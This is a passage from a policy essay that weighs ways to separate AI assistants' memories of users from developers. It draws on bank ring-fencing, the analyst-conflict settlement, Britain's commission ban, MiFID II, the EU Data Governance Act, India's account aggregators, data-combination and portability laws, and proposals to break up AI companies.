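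Moving people's memories to a separate company could have a similar side effect. Retail banks found another way to earn money from the deposits that ring-fencing kept from investment banks. A memory company would have the same reason to look for new uses for its records once developers could no longer use them freely. Insurers, employers and lenders might all pay for access, so a separation law would have to limit those uses as well.

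#### Whether the fence works

The review found that large retail banks had become safer and easier to supervise, and that ring-fencing had contributed. It found no evidence of banks "tunnelling under" the fence. This is a better record than Telstra's in Australia, partly because a supervisor can check capital, loans and deposits in a bank's accounts. It is much harder to check whether a remembered fact has influenced an assistant's advice.

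But the review also found that the ring-fence no longer covered every service the economy needed. In 2011, the services officials considered critical were mainly deposits and overdrafts for households and small businesses. Regulators now also count some investment banking and lending between financial institutions, which the law keeps outside the ring-fence. Under the original plan, the authorities could save the ring-fenced bank in a crisis and let the rest of the group go bankrupt. The Bank of England told the panel that letting the rest of a major banking group go bankrupt would probably do too much damage to be a credible option.

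The resolution regime, another set of reforms, lets the authorities manage the failure of a whole banking group while keeping its essential services open. The panel thought this was becoming a better answer than ring-fencing to the problem of banks that are too big to fail. It recommended keeping the ring-fence for now and eventually giving the authorities the power to release banks from it if they could manage those banks' failure safely.

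The same could happen to a legal definition of a memory store. A law written in 2024 to cover saved notes would have missed background summaries of past chats, and one written to cover chats would miss a record of the apps and websites someone uses. Legislators could let a regulator update the definition, though the British reforms show that flexible rules can also become looser.

#### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

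On 4 February 2025 the government raised the threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion of deposits and exempted most retail-focused banks that do little trading. It also made it easier for ring-fenced banks to finance trade and invest in small companies.

The Treasury's review of May 2026 went further but kept the basic separation. According to MPA's *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*, some in the industry had wanted to abolish the separation. The main proposal is a New Growth Allowance, which would let a ring-fenced bank do business that is otherwise forbidden, worth up to 10% of its assets, weighted by credit risk. The government says this could support up to £80 billion of financing. In its July consultation, the Treasury also proposed letting ring-fenced banks offer more kinds of financial protection to companies and lend to more kinds of fund.

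Some of the detailed rules would move from legislation into the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the banking supervisor. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft bill would require the PRA to make further ring-fencing rules only if the existing provisions were insufficient. The consultation closed on 8 September 2026. The allowance is not yet in force, as the Treasury plans to put the final order before Parliament in 2027, after the accompanying bill has passed.

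The 10% allowance resembles the Federal Reserve's revenue caps, which started at 5% and ended with repeal. The British government says it wants to uphold the ring-fence, and a small allowance may be sensible for a rule about financial risk, because a bank that keeps 90% of its business in safer activities is still fairly safe. A 10% allowance would make less sense for user memories, because a developer could choose to access the 10% that record people's fears, debts and bad weeks.

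Another part of the package would suit memory even less. PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026) reports that the PRA proposed in July to remove its rules on services shared across the fence, which would make it easier for banks to run computer systems and other back-office work for both sides together. This need not endanger depositors if the systems keep working when one side fails. But a shared computer system could let information cross the barrier around a memory store, so a separation law would have to be strictest about shared systems.

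### Knowing the product and knowing the customer

Glass-Steagall's critics have good evidence that banks did not generally use their knowledge of borrowers to cheat investors. But the shoe factory's bank knew about the product it was selling, whereas a memory store with two years of conversations contains information about the buyer. The bond studies are therefore most relevant to the risk Acemoglu and colleagues describe, in which a platform knows which products will disappoint. They don't show how a seller would use a record of someone's weak moments.

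A bank in the 1920s also knew the buyers who kept their savings with it. It could have seen who had just inherited money or who never questioned an adviser. The studies don't test whether banks used this information, because prices and default rates describe a whole bond issue, not individual sales. A sound bond could still be a bad choice for a widow who put all her savings into it and needed the money the next year. Britain's ring-fence doesn't provide a test either, because the ring-fenced bank keeps both its customers' records and the products it sells them.

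To study that kind of misuse, researchers would need to know who bought each bond, what the bank knew about them, and whether it treated trusting customers differently. Developers of AI assistants could keep similar records of which offer a user saw, which memories the model had read, and whether the user accepted. A law could give inspectors access to these records wherever the memory store was kept. Keeping the records could conflict with requiring developers to delete released memories quickly, so the law might have the memory company or an independent auditor hold them instead.

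## Financial advice separated from sales

During the technology boom of the late 1990s, many Americans bought shares on the advice of analysts whose employers wanted business from the companies they recommended. This is the closest financial parallel to a manipulative assistant, because the customer wants an honest answer and the adviser earns more by giving a different one. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union responded mainly by changing how advisers were paid, and did not stop them from knowing their customers.

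### How banks paid their analysts

A securities analyst studies companies and tells investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Large banks employed analysts alongside investment bankers, who earn fees from companies for selling new shares and arranging mergers. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes investigators' allegations that these banks based analysts' pay partly on how much they helped the bankers, and that the bankers helped to evaluate the analysts' work. Analysts also allegedly joined sales pitches in which bankers implicitly promised favourable research.

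Suppose a bank expects a $10 million fee for selling a software company's shares and promises the analyst 2% of it. She earns $200,000 if her enthusiasm helps win the deal, and nothing if she tells investors to sell. At one point in the boom, analysts issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

Ten firms agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement with federal and state authorities in April 2003, and two more accepted much the same terms in 2004. According to the SEC, the federal securities regulator, the first ten agreed to pay $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits, $432.5 million to fund independent research for their customers, and $80 million for investor education. They neither admitted nor denied the charges. The settlement also changed how the firms worked.

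| | Before | Under the settlement | A similar rule for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Partly tied to banking revenue | No tie to banking revenue; a significant part depends on the quality and accuracy of research | People who train the model earn no bonus from advertising |
| Reporting lines | Bankers helped to evaluate analysts | Research has its own managers, budget and compliance staff | Advertising managers have no say over the model team |
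| Contact | Analysts pitched for banking business | No pitching; bankers may ask for views on a deal only through research managers or with compliance staff present | Advertising staff may discuss the model only with a compliance officer present |
| Choice of subject | Bankers influenced which companies analysts covered | Bankers have no say about individual companies | Advertisers cannot influence which products the assistant discusses |

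The firms kept both businesses, so this was functional separation. SEC's *Addendum A*, which contains the terms, even let an analyst's pay rise with the results of the firm as a whole. That looks like a serious gap, but it greatly weakens the incentive. If the firm shares 1% of its fees among 5,000 employees, the software deal earns the analyst

$10 million × 1% ÷ 5,000 = $20

instead of $200,000. Senior managers still have much more at stake. An AI model has no salary, but training rewards shape its answers much more directly than a bonus shapes an analyst's. A developer that copied the settlement would therefore need to keep advertising revenue out of those rewards as well as out of its employees' pay.

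### What happened to the recommendations

By June 2003 the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations had fallen to 3 to 1. But it had been falling since mid-2000, two years before the first new rules took effect, so the stock market crash probably explains part of the change. More useful studies compare *affiliated* analysts, whose employer does banking business with the company they rate, with other analysts.

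*Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) examined ratings from July 1995 to December 2003. Before the new rules, a broker's underwriting tie to a company raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50%. Afterwards this effect largely disappeared. But some of the broader shift towards more negative ratings was only a change of labels. Brokers had been using "hold" for shares they expected to do badly, and the ten large firms in the settlement began to call these shares "sell".

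Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared November 2000 to August 2002 with September 2002 to December 2004. They found that in the later period affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than unaffiliated analysts to be optimistic, but were still reluctant to issue negative ratings.

The results look less reassuring over a longer period and with a wider definition of a business tie. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises a study of 1998 to 2009 by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They compared each analyst's rating with the median rating for the same share. Unlike most earlier researchers, they counted debt underwriting and merger advice as ties, as well as share sales.

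At the 12 firms in the settlement, the extra optimism of affiliated analysts fell by as much as 81%. It remained strong at other banks, even though industry-wide rules already stopped bankers from supervising analysts and banned bonuses for particular deals. Larocque and her co-authors think the investigation and punishment gave the 12 firms more to lose from biased ratings. Those firms also faced stricter rules and outside monitors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of punishment from that of a stronger barrier. Either way, a general rule that developers must keep advertising away from their models might achieve little without serious enforcement.

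The remaining bias at the 12 firms came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New analysts showed none, and by the end of the study the bias had disappeared. A developer could retrain its model much faster than a bank replaces its staff, but it would have to avoid training the new model on answers shaped by the old rewards.

### Who was fooled, and what the reform cost

Economists disagree about how much the biased ratings hurt investors. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that share prices and trading responded as though investors recognised the conflicts and discounted the advice. Madureira found that investors only partly adjusted for the bias before the reforms. GAO also cites research by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari suggesting that misleading ratings transferred wealth from individual investors to institutions.

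These findings are compatible, because professional investors can correct a share price while amateurs still buy at the wrong time. Users of an assistant are more like the amateurs. If the assistant recommends an unsuitable pension to our vegetarian, no market of better-informed people corrects the advice before she acts on it. The evidence that share prices allowed for bias should therefore give users little reassurance.

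The reforms also had drawbacks. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations overall became less informative to investors. Many firms had replaced five ratings with three. A "buy" became more informative, but neutral and negative ratings became less so. GAO found mixed results in other research. One study found that investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, and another found that forecasts became less biased.

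Many top-ranked analysts also left, which *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016) attributes to the ban on linking their pay to banking revenue. Developers might similarly lose talented people if only the advertising side could offer large bonuses.

Some bias may also have moved to a new label, where a regulator that checked only the main ratings would have missed it. After the settlement, analysts began to mark a few shares as "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* finds that the companies chosen were more likely to be banking clients. Top picks were still more valuable to investors on average than ordinary "buy" recommendations, but only institutions could tell the good ones from the bad.

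The barriers also did not always work. Inspectors found deficiencies in eight of 36 examinations of the settlement firms between 2005 and 2010. Most were minor, but one firm's system for blocking messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months.

### The end of the settlement

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. A court removed or changed some of them in 2010, and on 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) consented to ending the rest. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports in *Time to Move On* that the court has approved the change. FINRA's Rule 2241 has covered the same conflicts since 2015.

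Rule 2241 still bars bankers from supervising analysts, influencing their pay or seeing draft research, and it applies to more than 250 firms beyond those in the settlement. It doesn't require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts, and Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, has criticised the decision to drop that requirement. Cook replies that the stricter terms didn't prevent violations in 2014, when analysts at settlement firms and an analyst at another firm broke the rules on seeking banking business.

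One incident can't show that the stricter terms were useless, and the study by Larocque and her co-authors gives some reason to worry about relying on industry-wide rules, though its data end in 2009, before Rule 2241. Supporters of the change also hope it will encourage more research. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, predicts lower compliance costs and wider coverage of companies. Coverage has been shrinking, particularly for smaller companies, but Cook attributes this to several causes, so ending the settlement may not do much to reverse it.

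### Britain bans commissions

Britain went further and banned commission on investment advice at the end of 2012. Until then, many financial advisers charged their customers nothing directly and took commission from the companies whose products they sold. A typical fund might pay 3% of the sum invested and 0.5% a year after that, while some insurance bonds paid 7% at the start. An adviser whose customer had £50,000 could earn £1,500 by recommending the fund, £3,500 by recommending the bond, or nothing by recommending that she pay off her mortgage.

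The Retail Distribution Review rules ban commission on investment recommendations, so advisers now have to agree a fee with the customer. The rules also raised the qualifications advisers need, which makes the effect of the ban harder to isolate. They left out most mortgages and life insurance.

A 2014 review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, found that products that had paid high commissions lost sales after the ban. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, although some customers paid more for advice. This is good evidence that commissions had influenced what advisers sold, but weaker evidence that customers ended up richer, which would take many years to measure.

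The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, as several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers and some advisers left instead of taking new exams. A government review in 2016 reported that the share of advice firms asking clients to have at least £100,000 to invest had risen from 13% to 32% in two years.

Small savers were at risk of losing access to advice. Suppose advice costs £900 to provide, whatever the customer's wealth. A 3% commission brings in £300 from someone with £10,000 and £3,000 from someone with £100,000, so the richer customer subsidises the poorer one. Once each customer pays for her own advice, the small saver must pay 9% of her savings. Some people who went without advice may have avoided a bad product, but others lost help they needed.

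Even with the ban, British rules still require advisers to ask about a customer's income, debts, experience and goals, because advice that ignores these is likely to be unsuitable. The regulator wanted advisers to know their customers well and to have no reason to exploit that knowledge.

### Europe separates payment for research

The American settlement removed one source of money for analysts, but investors still paid for research through the commissions on their trades. This gave analysts a reason to write whatever made people trade. In January 2018, a European law known as MiFID II began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately.

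Suppose a manager trades £500 million of shares a year and pays brokers 0.1%, or £500,000. Carrying out the trades costs only £200,000. The other £300,000 buys research with the money of savers, who often don't know the amount. Under the new rule, the manager had to pay the £300,000 herself or get her clients to agree to a research budget.

Most managers chose to pay for research themselves, and they bought less of it. The FCA found in 2019 that research budgets had fallen by 20% to 30%, and estimated that investors in shares had saved about £180 million in 2018. Fewer analysts covered European companies, though the remaining analysts' forecasts tended to improve. Researchers disagree about whether small companies suffered more than large ones.

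The rule also caused trouble for American brokers. *Need for Continued MiFID II Relief* (2023), from the securities trade association SIFMA, explains that brokers who accepted separate payments for research risked having to register as investment advisers. The SEC's staff gave them temporary relief from 2017 until July 2023.

Governments then loosened the rule, largely because they feared that thin coverage made their stock markets less attractive, especially to smaller companies. The European Union exempted research on smaller companies in 2021 and agreed in 2024 to let managers combine the payments again for companies of any size. Britain did the same in August 2024. Managers who combine the payments must still set budgets and track their spending, so clients keep some protection.

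Investment research is hard to fund through separate payments because people who don't buy it can still benefit, for example when it makes share prices more accurate. An assistant's answers mostly benefit the person who asked, so assistants are more like financial advice funded by commissions, where wealthier or more profitable customers helped pay for everyone else's advice.

### Advertising limits and duties of care for assistants

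Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, applies the same thinking to assistants. Writing in April for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, he proposes three measures for the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. The first would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A provider could carry advertisements only if it showed that its product doesn't respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy.

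OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health, but Goutbeek's test applies to the whole product. ChatGPT responds when people are distressed, so it would apparently have to give up advertising or become much colder. Goutbeek also proposes a narrower fallback, a ban on paid influence within answers. He points out that no major provider sells such influence yet, so a ban would face less opposition now than after companies came to depend on the revenue.

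Goutbeek argues for removing advertising because the company pays for more computing when a subscriber asks more questions, so its ideal subscriber gets a lot of value from little use. That is only partly convincing, because a company also wants subscribers to renew, and users' attachment to a model can therefore be profitable with or without advertising. Goutbeek himself describes how OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days after users who had grown attached to it protested, at a time when ChatGPT carried no advertisements.

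His second measure, a duty of care, deals with this better. It would apply whenever people use an assistant for emotional support, however the company markets it. Providers would have to involve clinical experts, monitor outcomes and direct people to professional help when appropriate. The law would also ban practices such as making a user feel guilty for ending a conversation. Providers would have to let users take their data elsewhere, and would have to plan for the withdrawal of a companion that people rely on.

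A developer would struggle to monitor outcomes if a separation law stopped it from keeping or reading conversations. The memory company or an independent auditor could look for warning signs instead, but the law would have to specify who was responsible for acting on them.

Goutbeek's third measure is independent testing, modelled on Europe's crash-test ratings for cars. He cites research finding that five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Ratings for flattery and emotional pressure could influence developers in a similar way if the tests included long conversations in which the AI had a memory of the user, though these tests would be much harder to standardise than crash tests.

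The model People-First Chatbot Bill in the United States concentrates on data. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says its privacy provisions address the use of chatbot inferences for advertising and the unrequested classification of a user's personality. These limits, like those in the similarly named House bill, would make it harder to target offers at a person's weaknesses. They wouldn't stop a developer from earning money when its assistant changes what people buy, because it could still sell advertising that is the same in every conversation.

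ITIF thinks that restricting personalisation can leave people worse off. It argues that someone choosing among millions of products has more practical freedom when a system remembers her needs and narrows the options, since she can always reject its suggestions. It also cites research linking Europe's data protection law to lower investment in young technology companies and a stronger position for large ones. It wants regulators to encourage openness, user control and portability, and then to act against harm that has been demonstrated.

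These arguments are stronger against limiting memory than against limiting commissions. British advisers still personalise their advice, and an assistant without advertising could too. ITIF prefers acting on demonstrated harm, but the harm can be hard to notice, as it was for amateur investors. People can reject a suggestion only if they have some reason to doubt it, and a regulator may not find the harm until years later.

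### Cutting the payment or moving the data

As a rough comparison based on the earlier worked example, withholding personal context removes a share *b*/(1 + *b*) of an assistant's influence. Cutting the revenue from influence by the same share would reduce manipulation just as much. That cut would be about 5% if context increases influence as little as it did in the British political experiments, or 25% if it increases influence as much as it increased inappropriate agreement in the Meta study.

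A ban on sales commissions would probably exceed both thresholds for a developer that earned most of its revenue from influence through commissions, and it would let users keep their personalised answers. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes, but a developer that earns less from each user also loses less when one leaves, which would offset some of the benefit.

Payment rules also can't remove flattery that a model learned from users' approval. They are less effective than withholding context if a few entries, such as a record of when someone spends impulsively, make manipulation far more profitable. A law could therefore ban all payment for sales and require only those entries to be withheld.

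### Who would lose free access

People who can't afford a subscription have the most to lose from an advertising ban. Goutbeek replies that if AI therapy works, health services should test and provide it, and if it doesn't, people lose little when free access ends. He overlooks everyone who uses the same assistant for homework, job applications or recipes. Under his first proposal, they could lose a free service because other people confide in it.

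The loss might be small for now. In August, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so OpenAI could probably keep a free version without it. That will be less certain if advertising grows and the company uses the money to give free users better models or more messages. Subscriptions are also harder to afford for students and people in poorer countries, much as a fixed fee for advice is a greater burden on someone with £10,000 than on someone with £100,000.

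A narrower rule could preserve more free access. It would let developers sell labelled advertisements for a flat fee but bar them from taking payment for clicks, sales or anything the assistant says. This would probably bring in less money, because advertisers pay more readily for results they can measure. Developers would also still want more conversations in which to show advertisements, so the rule would reduce biased recommendations more than it would reduce the pursuit of engagement.

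## Laws that keep holders of personal data apart from its users

Payment rules don't change who holds a company's records about its customers, but a few laws restrict who may hold such records or which ones a company may combine. The closest parallel to a separate memory company is the kind of business covered by a European law on companies that pass data between others.

### Europe's data intermediaries

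The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. A memory company that served several assistants might well count as one, but a developer that stores memories only for its own assistant would not, because it doesn't connect two parties.

Article 12 of the Act sets the conditions for these companies:

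- An intermediary must provide the service through a separate legal person, and may use the data only to make it available to others.
- Its prices can't depend on whether a customer also uses other services from the same company or a related one.
- It may use records of people's activity, such as times and locations, only to develop the service, which includes detecting fraud.
- When it helps people exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest and explain the intended uses before they consent.
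- It must keep a log, and must let people retrieve stored data if it becomes insolvent.

The third condition would matter for memory because a list of which assistants asked about the debts of the vegetarian in our example, and when, is revealing even without the answers.

Article 12 requires only legal separation, so OpenAI could own an intermediary. It also doesn't bind the companies that receive the data, which are subject to general data protection law instead.

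Few companies have entered this business. According to a European Commission staff paper of November 2025, officials had expected 100 to 150 intermediaries, but only 27 had registered. This was partly because governments were slow. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 countries that had not named an authority to supervise intermediaries, and six still hadn't done so by the time of the paper.

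The rules also made it hard to make money. At a meeting of the EU's expert board on data, half of respondents said the requirement for a separate legal person was especially burdensome. The Commission estimates that a separate company costs about €2,125 to form and up to €40,000 a year to run, out of fixed costs of roughly €250,000. One mid-sized company put its overhead at more than €1 million.

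Those sums would be trivial for a large developer, and even a small intermediary would still have to cover the other five-sixths of its fixed costs. Companies had a more serious complaint about the limits on what intermediaries may sell. Almost all of them told the Commission that they struggled to find a sound financial model without offering additional services, and some said that limits on enriching and analysing data held them back. A memory company would run into the same limits, because it has to summarise conversations, correct old entries and choose what is relevant. Article 12 lets intermediaries offer tools such as storage and curation at the user's request, but it was written for companies that pass data along largely as they receive it.

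### The plan to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. Intermediaries would no longer have to register or set up a separate company. The Commission predicted that this would add 21 to 36 intermediaries, but it based that figure on the 150 it had once expected. The same percentage increase on the 27 that existed would add about four to six.

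National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, revised the proposal. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would weaken the separation.

| | Law in force | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Every data intermediary | Only those that want to register and use an EU label |
| Separation from other services | A separate legal person | A functionally separate entity, with small companies exempt |
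| Using the data for something else | Forbidden | Allowed for an additional service that the customer explicitly requests |
| The largest platforms | No special rule | Companies designated as "gatekeepers" may not offer additional services |

The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two sides will then negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 12 stays in force until they finish.

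The European Parliament may want stricter terms. In a draft opinion, its legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) proposes stronger safeguards on how intermediaries reuse data, to protect their neutrality. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two other committees have drafted new rules on intermediaries. But Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political groups were still far from agreement in October.

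The Commission concedes that its changes could reduce oversight and users' trust, but expects little harm because the market is small. That reasoning would not hold for assistants, since a single memory company could hold records of hundreds of millions of people. A voluntary label also does not stop a developer from keeping its own store. Rudl adds that the Council wants to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", subject to people's right to object. A law that barred training on remembered facts would go against that proposal.

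### India's account aggregators

India has taken this kind of separation much further, though only for financial records. Under 2016 Reserve Bank of India directions, a licensed company called an *account aggregator* carries records from one financial institution to another with the customer's consent. It may not run any other business, keep the records or read them.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a loan of ₹200,000 and the lender asks for six months of her bank statements.

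1. The lender sends a request to her aggregator. It states which records it wants, why, how often it will fetch them and how long it will keep them.
2. She approves the request in the aggregator's app, which creates a digitally signed record of her consent.
3. The lender uses that record to ask for the statements and supplies an encryption key. The aggregator forwards both to her bank.
4. The bank checks the consent and encrypts the statements so that only the lender can open them.
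5. The aggregator passes the encrypted file to the lender, which decrypts it and decides on the loan.

She can withdraw her consent later. That stops further transfers but doesn't take back the statements the lender already has.

The system opened in September 2021. Four years later, India's finance ministry said about 112 million people had linked accounts to it, far more than Solid or any European intermediary has attracted. The system had advantages that a memory store would lack. Bank statements look much alike everywhere, the regulators of the sending institutions supported the scheme, and lenders were willing to pay for the records.

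Aggregators earn little from transfers, however. Lenders and other recipients usually pay the aggregator for each one. An aggregator that charged ₹5 would need 200 million transfers a year to earn ₹1 billion, or roughly $11 million. PhonePe, one of the country's largest payment companies, announced in 2025 that it was leaving the business. Some aggregators belong to groups that make money elsewhere. Anumati, for example, belongs to Perfios, which sells lenders software for analysing bank statements. Anumati can't read the shopkeeper's statement, but Perfios can profit when a lender reads it.

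The number of consents also reveals little about how freely people gave them. A shopkeeper who needs a loan urgently will probably approve whatever the lender requests. The industry has written standard consent terms for common purposes, which should make excessive requests easier to spot. But an aggregator that earns a fee per transfer has no financial reason to reject them.

An aggregator also cannot see what a lender does with a statement after decrypting it. The wider Indian loan market gives some cause for worry. A Reserve Bank working group reported in 2021 that about 600 of the 1,100 or so lending apps it found were illegal. Those apps typically took contacts and photos straight from borrowers' phones, so they are not evidence that aggregators' customers misuse statements, but they explain why India lets only institutions under a financial regulator receive records through aggregators.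 A memory law could likewise license both the company that runs an outside memory store and the assistants that read from it.

An aggregator can work without reading any data because the lender asks for a fixed item, such as statements from January to June. This would be harder for a memory company, which has to choose which entries are relevant. It would need something like a sealed server to stop its staff from reading them.

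### Rules against combining data inside one company

In February 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites with people's Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. The company had made combining the data a condition of having an account, and the authority considered this an abuse of Facebook's market dominance because people had no comparable alternative. The order was meant to keep the data separate without breaking up the company.

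The order took more than five years to take full effect. A regional court suspended it in 2019, and Germany's highest civil court restored it in 2020. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may take data protection law into account. Facebook's parent, Meta, withdrew its appeal in October 2024 after giving users more control over whether it links their accounts.

By then the EU had made a similar principle a general rule for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the Commission designates under the Digital Markets Act. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or uses data from one service in another. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year.

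For assistants, such a rule would prevent memory from being used for advertising while still letting the assistant use what it remembers. European law may already have this effect. When Meta began using AI conversations to personalise advertisements in December 2025, it left out the EU, though general data protection law could also explain that.

The effect of such a law then depends on how the company asks for consent. In late 2023, Meta gave Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and agreeing to personalised advertising. The European Commission decided that this was not a real choice and in April 2025 fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of its revenue. Meta later agreed to offer advertising that uses less personal data.

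A rule of this kind also has a gap that matters more for assistants than for social networks. It governs data that passes from one service to another, and a developer could argue that remembering, answering and advertising are one service. ChatGPT, for example, shows advertisements beneath its replies in the same app. A legislator would have to list remembering, answering and advertising as distinct uses instead of relying on the boundaries between products.

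### Laws on moving an assistant's memory

Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to share a user's data with other services at her request, through an open protocol, and to keep that connection working. This goes beyond the usual right to download a file. The act covers posts and contacts on social networks, so it does not cover an assistant's memories.

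A law requiring ongoing access to assistants' memories would suit an independent memory store much better than today's import tools, which make a one-off copy that starts to go out of date the next day. In 2026, California and Kentucky considered bills on moving assistants' memories, but both had stalled in committee by the spring. European law gives people a right to move their data, but regulators read it as covering only what a person provided or a service observed, not what a company inferred, such as an insomnia diagnosis that ChatGPT might derive from one bad night's sleep.

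Under the Data Transfer Initiative's principles, which Riley (2025) sets out in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, users should be able to move any personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour. Services should transfer the data directly to one another, after checking each other's security and privacy practices. Riley hopes that voluntary tools will make further regulation unnecessary, but says regulators should step in if companies begin to block data transfers.

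Those checks are a weak point for a legal mandate. A developer that may refuse a transfer whenever it doubts the recipient's security has an excuse to turn away competitors, but if it may never refuse, someone could set up a fake assistant to collect people's secrets. India avoids this problem by having regulators decide who can receive records, and a memory law would probably need something similar.

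### Breaking up AI companies

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework for a National AI Charter Act, the most ambitious American plan for splitting AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the Act would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, rather than separate holders of personal data from its users. Every AI company would also need a federal charter, and Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more.

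Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, when asked at an event on 1 December, said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems. Her proposed split would keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but a developer could still run its model on rented computers and keep every user's memories.

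Other parts of the framework come closer. Chartered companies could not operate in search or social media, so Google and Meta would have to give up either those businesses or their assistants. Meta could then no longer sell advertisements on Instagram using what people tell its assistant, at least not within one company. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), a statement from Jayapal's office, says the plan would also ban commercial surveillance and stop companies from training AI on data gathered by tracking people online.

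The framework would also allow separation orders against companies that use market dominance to lock in users. A regulator might use this power against a developer that refused to let people take their memories elsewhere. But the regulator would first have to prove dominance, and the framework, which is not yet a bill, doesn't define "AI company". Jayapal's earlier attempt to break up large platforms, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, passed a House committee but never became law.

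American courts have been just as reluctant. Two federal judges found that Google held illegal monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company. In September 2025 the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. In the advertising case, a monitor will oversee Google's compliance.

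In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), two specialists discussed why Google avoided a breakup. Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, blamed the judges' lack of courage. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer now at Princeton, put more of the blame on the government's preparation. Google said its systems were next to impossible to separate, and the government didn't have the engineers to show otherwise. Kshirsagar pointed out that Google made this argument while advertising how good its AI was at rewriting code.

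A developer ordered to give up its memory store would surely make the same argument. That argument is easier to answer for memory than it was for advertising technology, at least for simple notes, which companies already export as text. A regulator should be ready to demonstrate a separated version before asking a judge to order one.

Antitrust law is a slow way to separate user memory from AI developers, because a court can order a split only after finding a violation. The current inquiries that *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes are about chip designs and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for distributing AI models. A law on transferring memories therefore looks more likely in the next few years than one that forces developers to sell them, though neither has passed yet.

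### What powers a law would need, and who would challenge it

No existing law contains everything that a working separation would require, though most of the pieces exist somewhere.

| Power | Why the law would need it | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid one owner from controlling both the developer and the memory company | A subsidiary's profits would go back to the developer | The Digital Markets Act allows structural remedies after three findings of non-compliance in eight years |
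| Make assistants accept outside stores | Developers could otherwise ignore them | Utah's rule for social networks |
| Limit what the developer keeps and what it trains on | It could rebuild the store from its replies | Section 222's limits on using calling records |
| License recipients and inspect logs | The memory company can't see what happens after release | India's rules for financial institutions |
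| Secure the memory company's funding | Few data intermediaries have found a business model | None of these laws |

In the United States, free speech would be an obvious ground for challenging such a law, as it was when US West fought the rules on calling records. The Supreme Court has since made such challenges easier. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. The court saw the law as singling out certain speakers and messages, because researchers and others could still use the same records. A rule that let a developer use a memory to suggest lunch but not to advertise a meal kit might face the same objection. A state could argue, however, that people's private confessions deserve more protection than the professional habits of doctors that Vermont was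 protecting. A ban on common ownership would avoid part of this problem, because it regulates who owns a business instead of what anyone may say.

Developers could also argue that the government was taking their property without compensation, particularly if the law covered profiles they had inferred. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. But it found no taking where a company had handed over its data knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. A separation law would therefore be safer if it gave notice and applied only to memories created afterwards. The drawback is that developers would keep their old profiles, unless the law also made them delete these within a few years.

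Congress could also override a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such attempt in June. That risk has receded for now. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that none of the three main federal proposals under discussion in early December would override stronger state laws.

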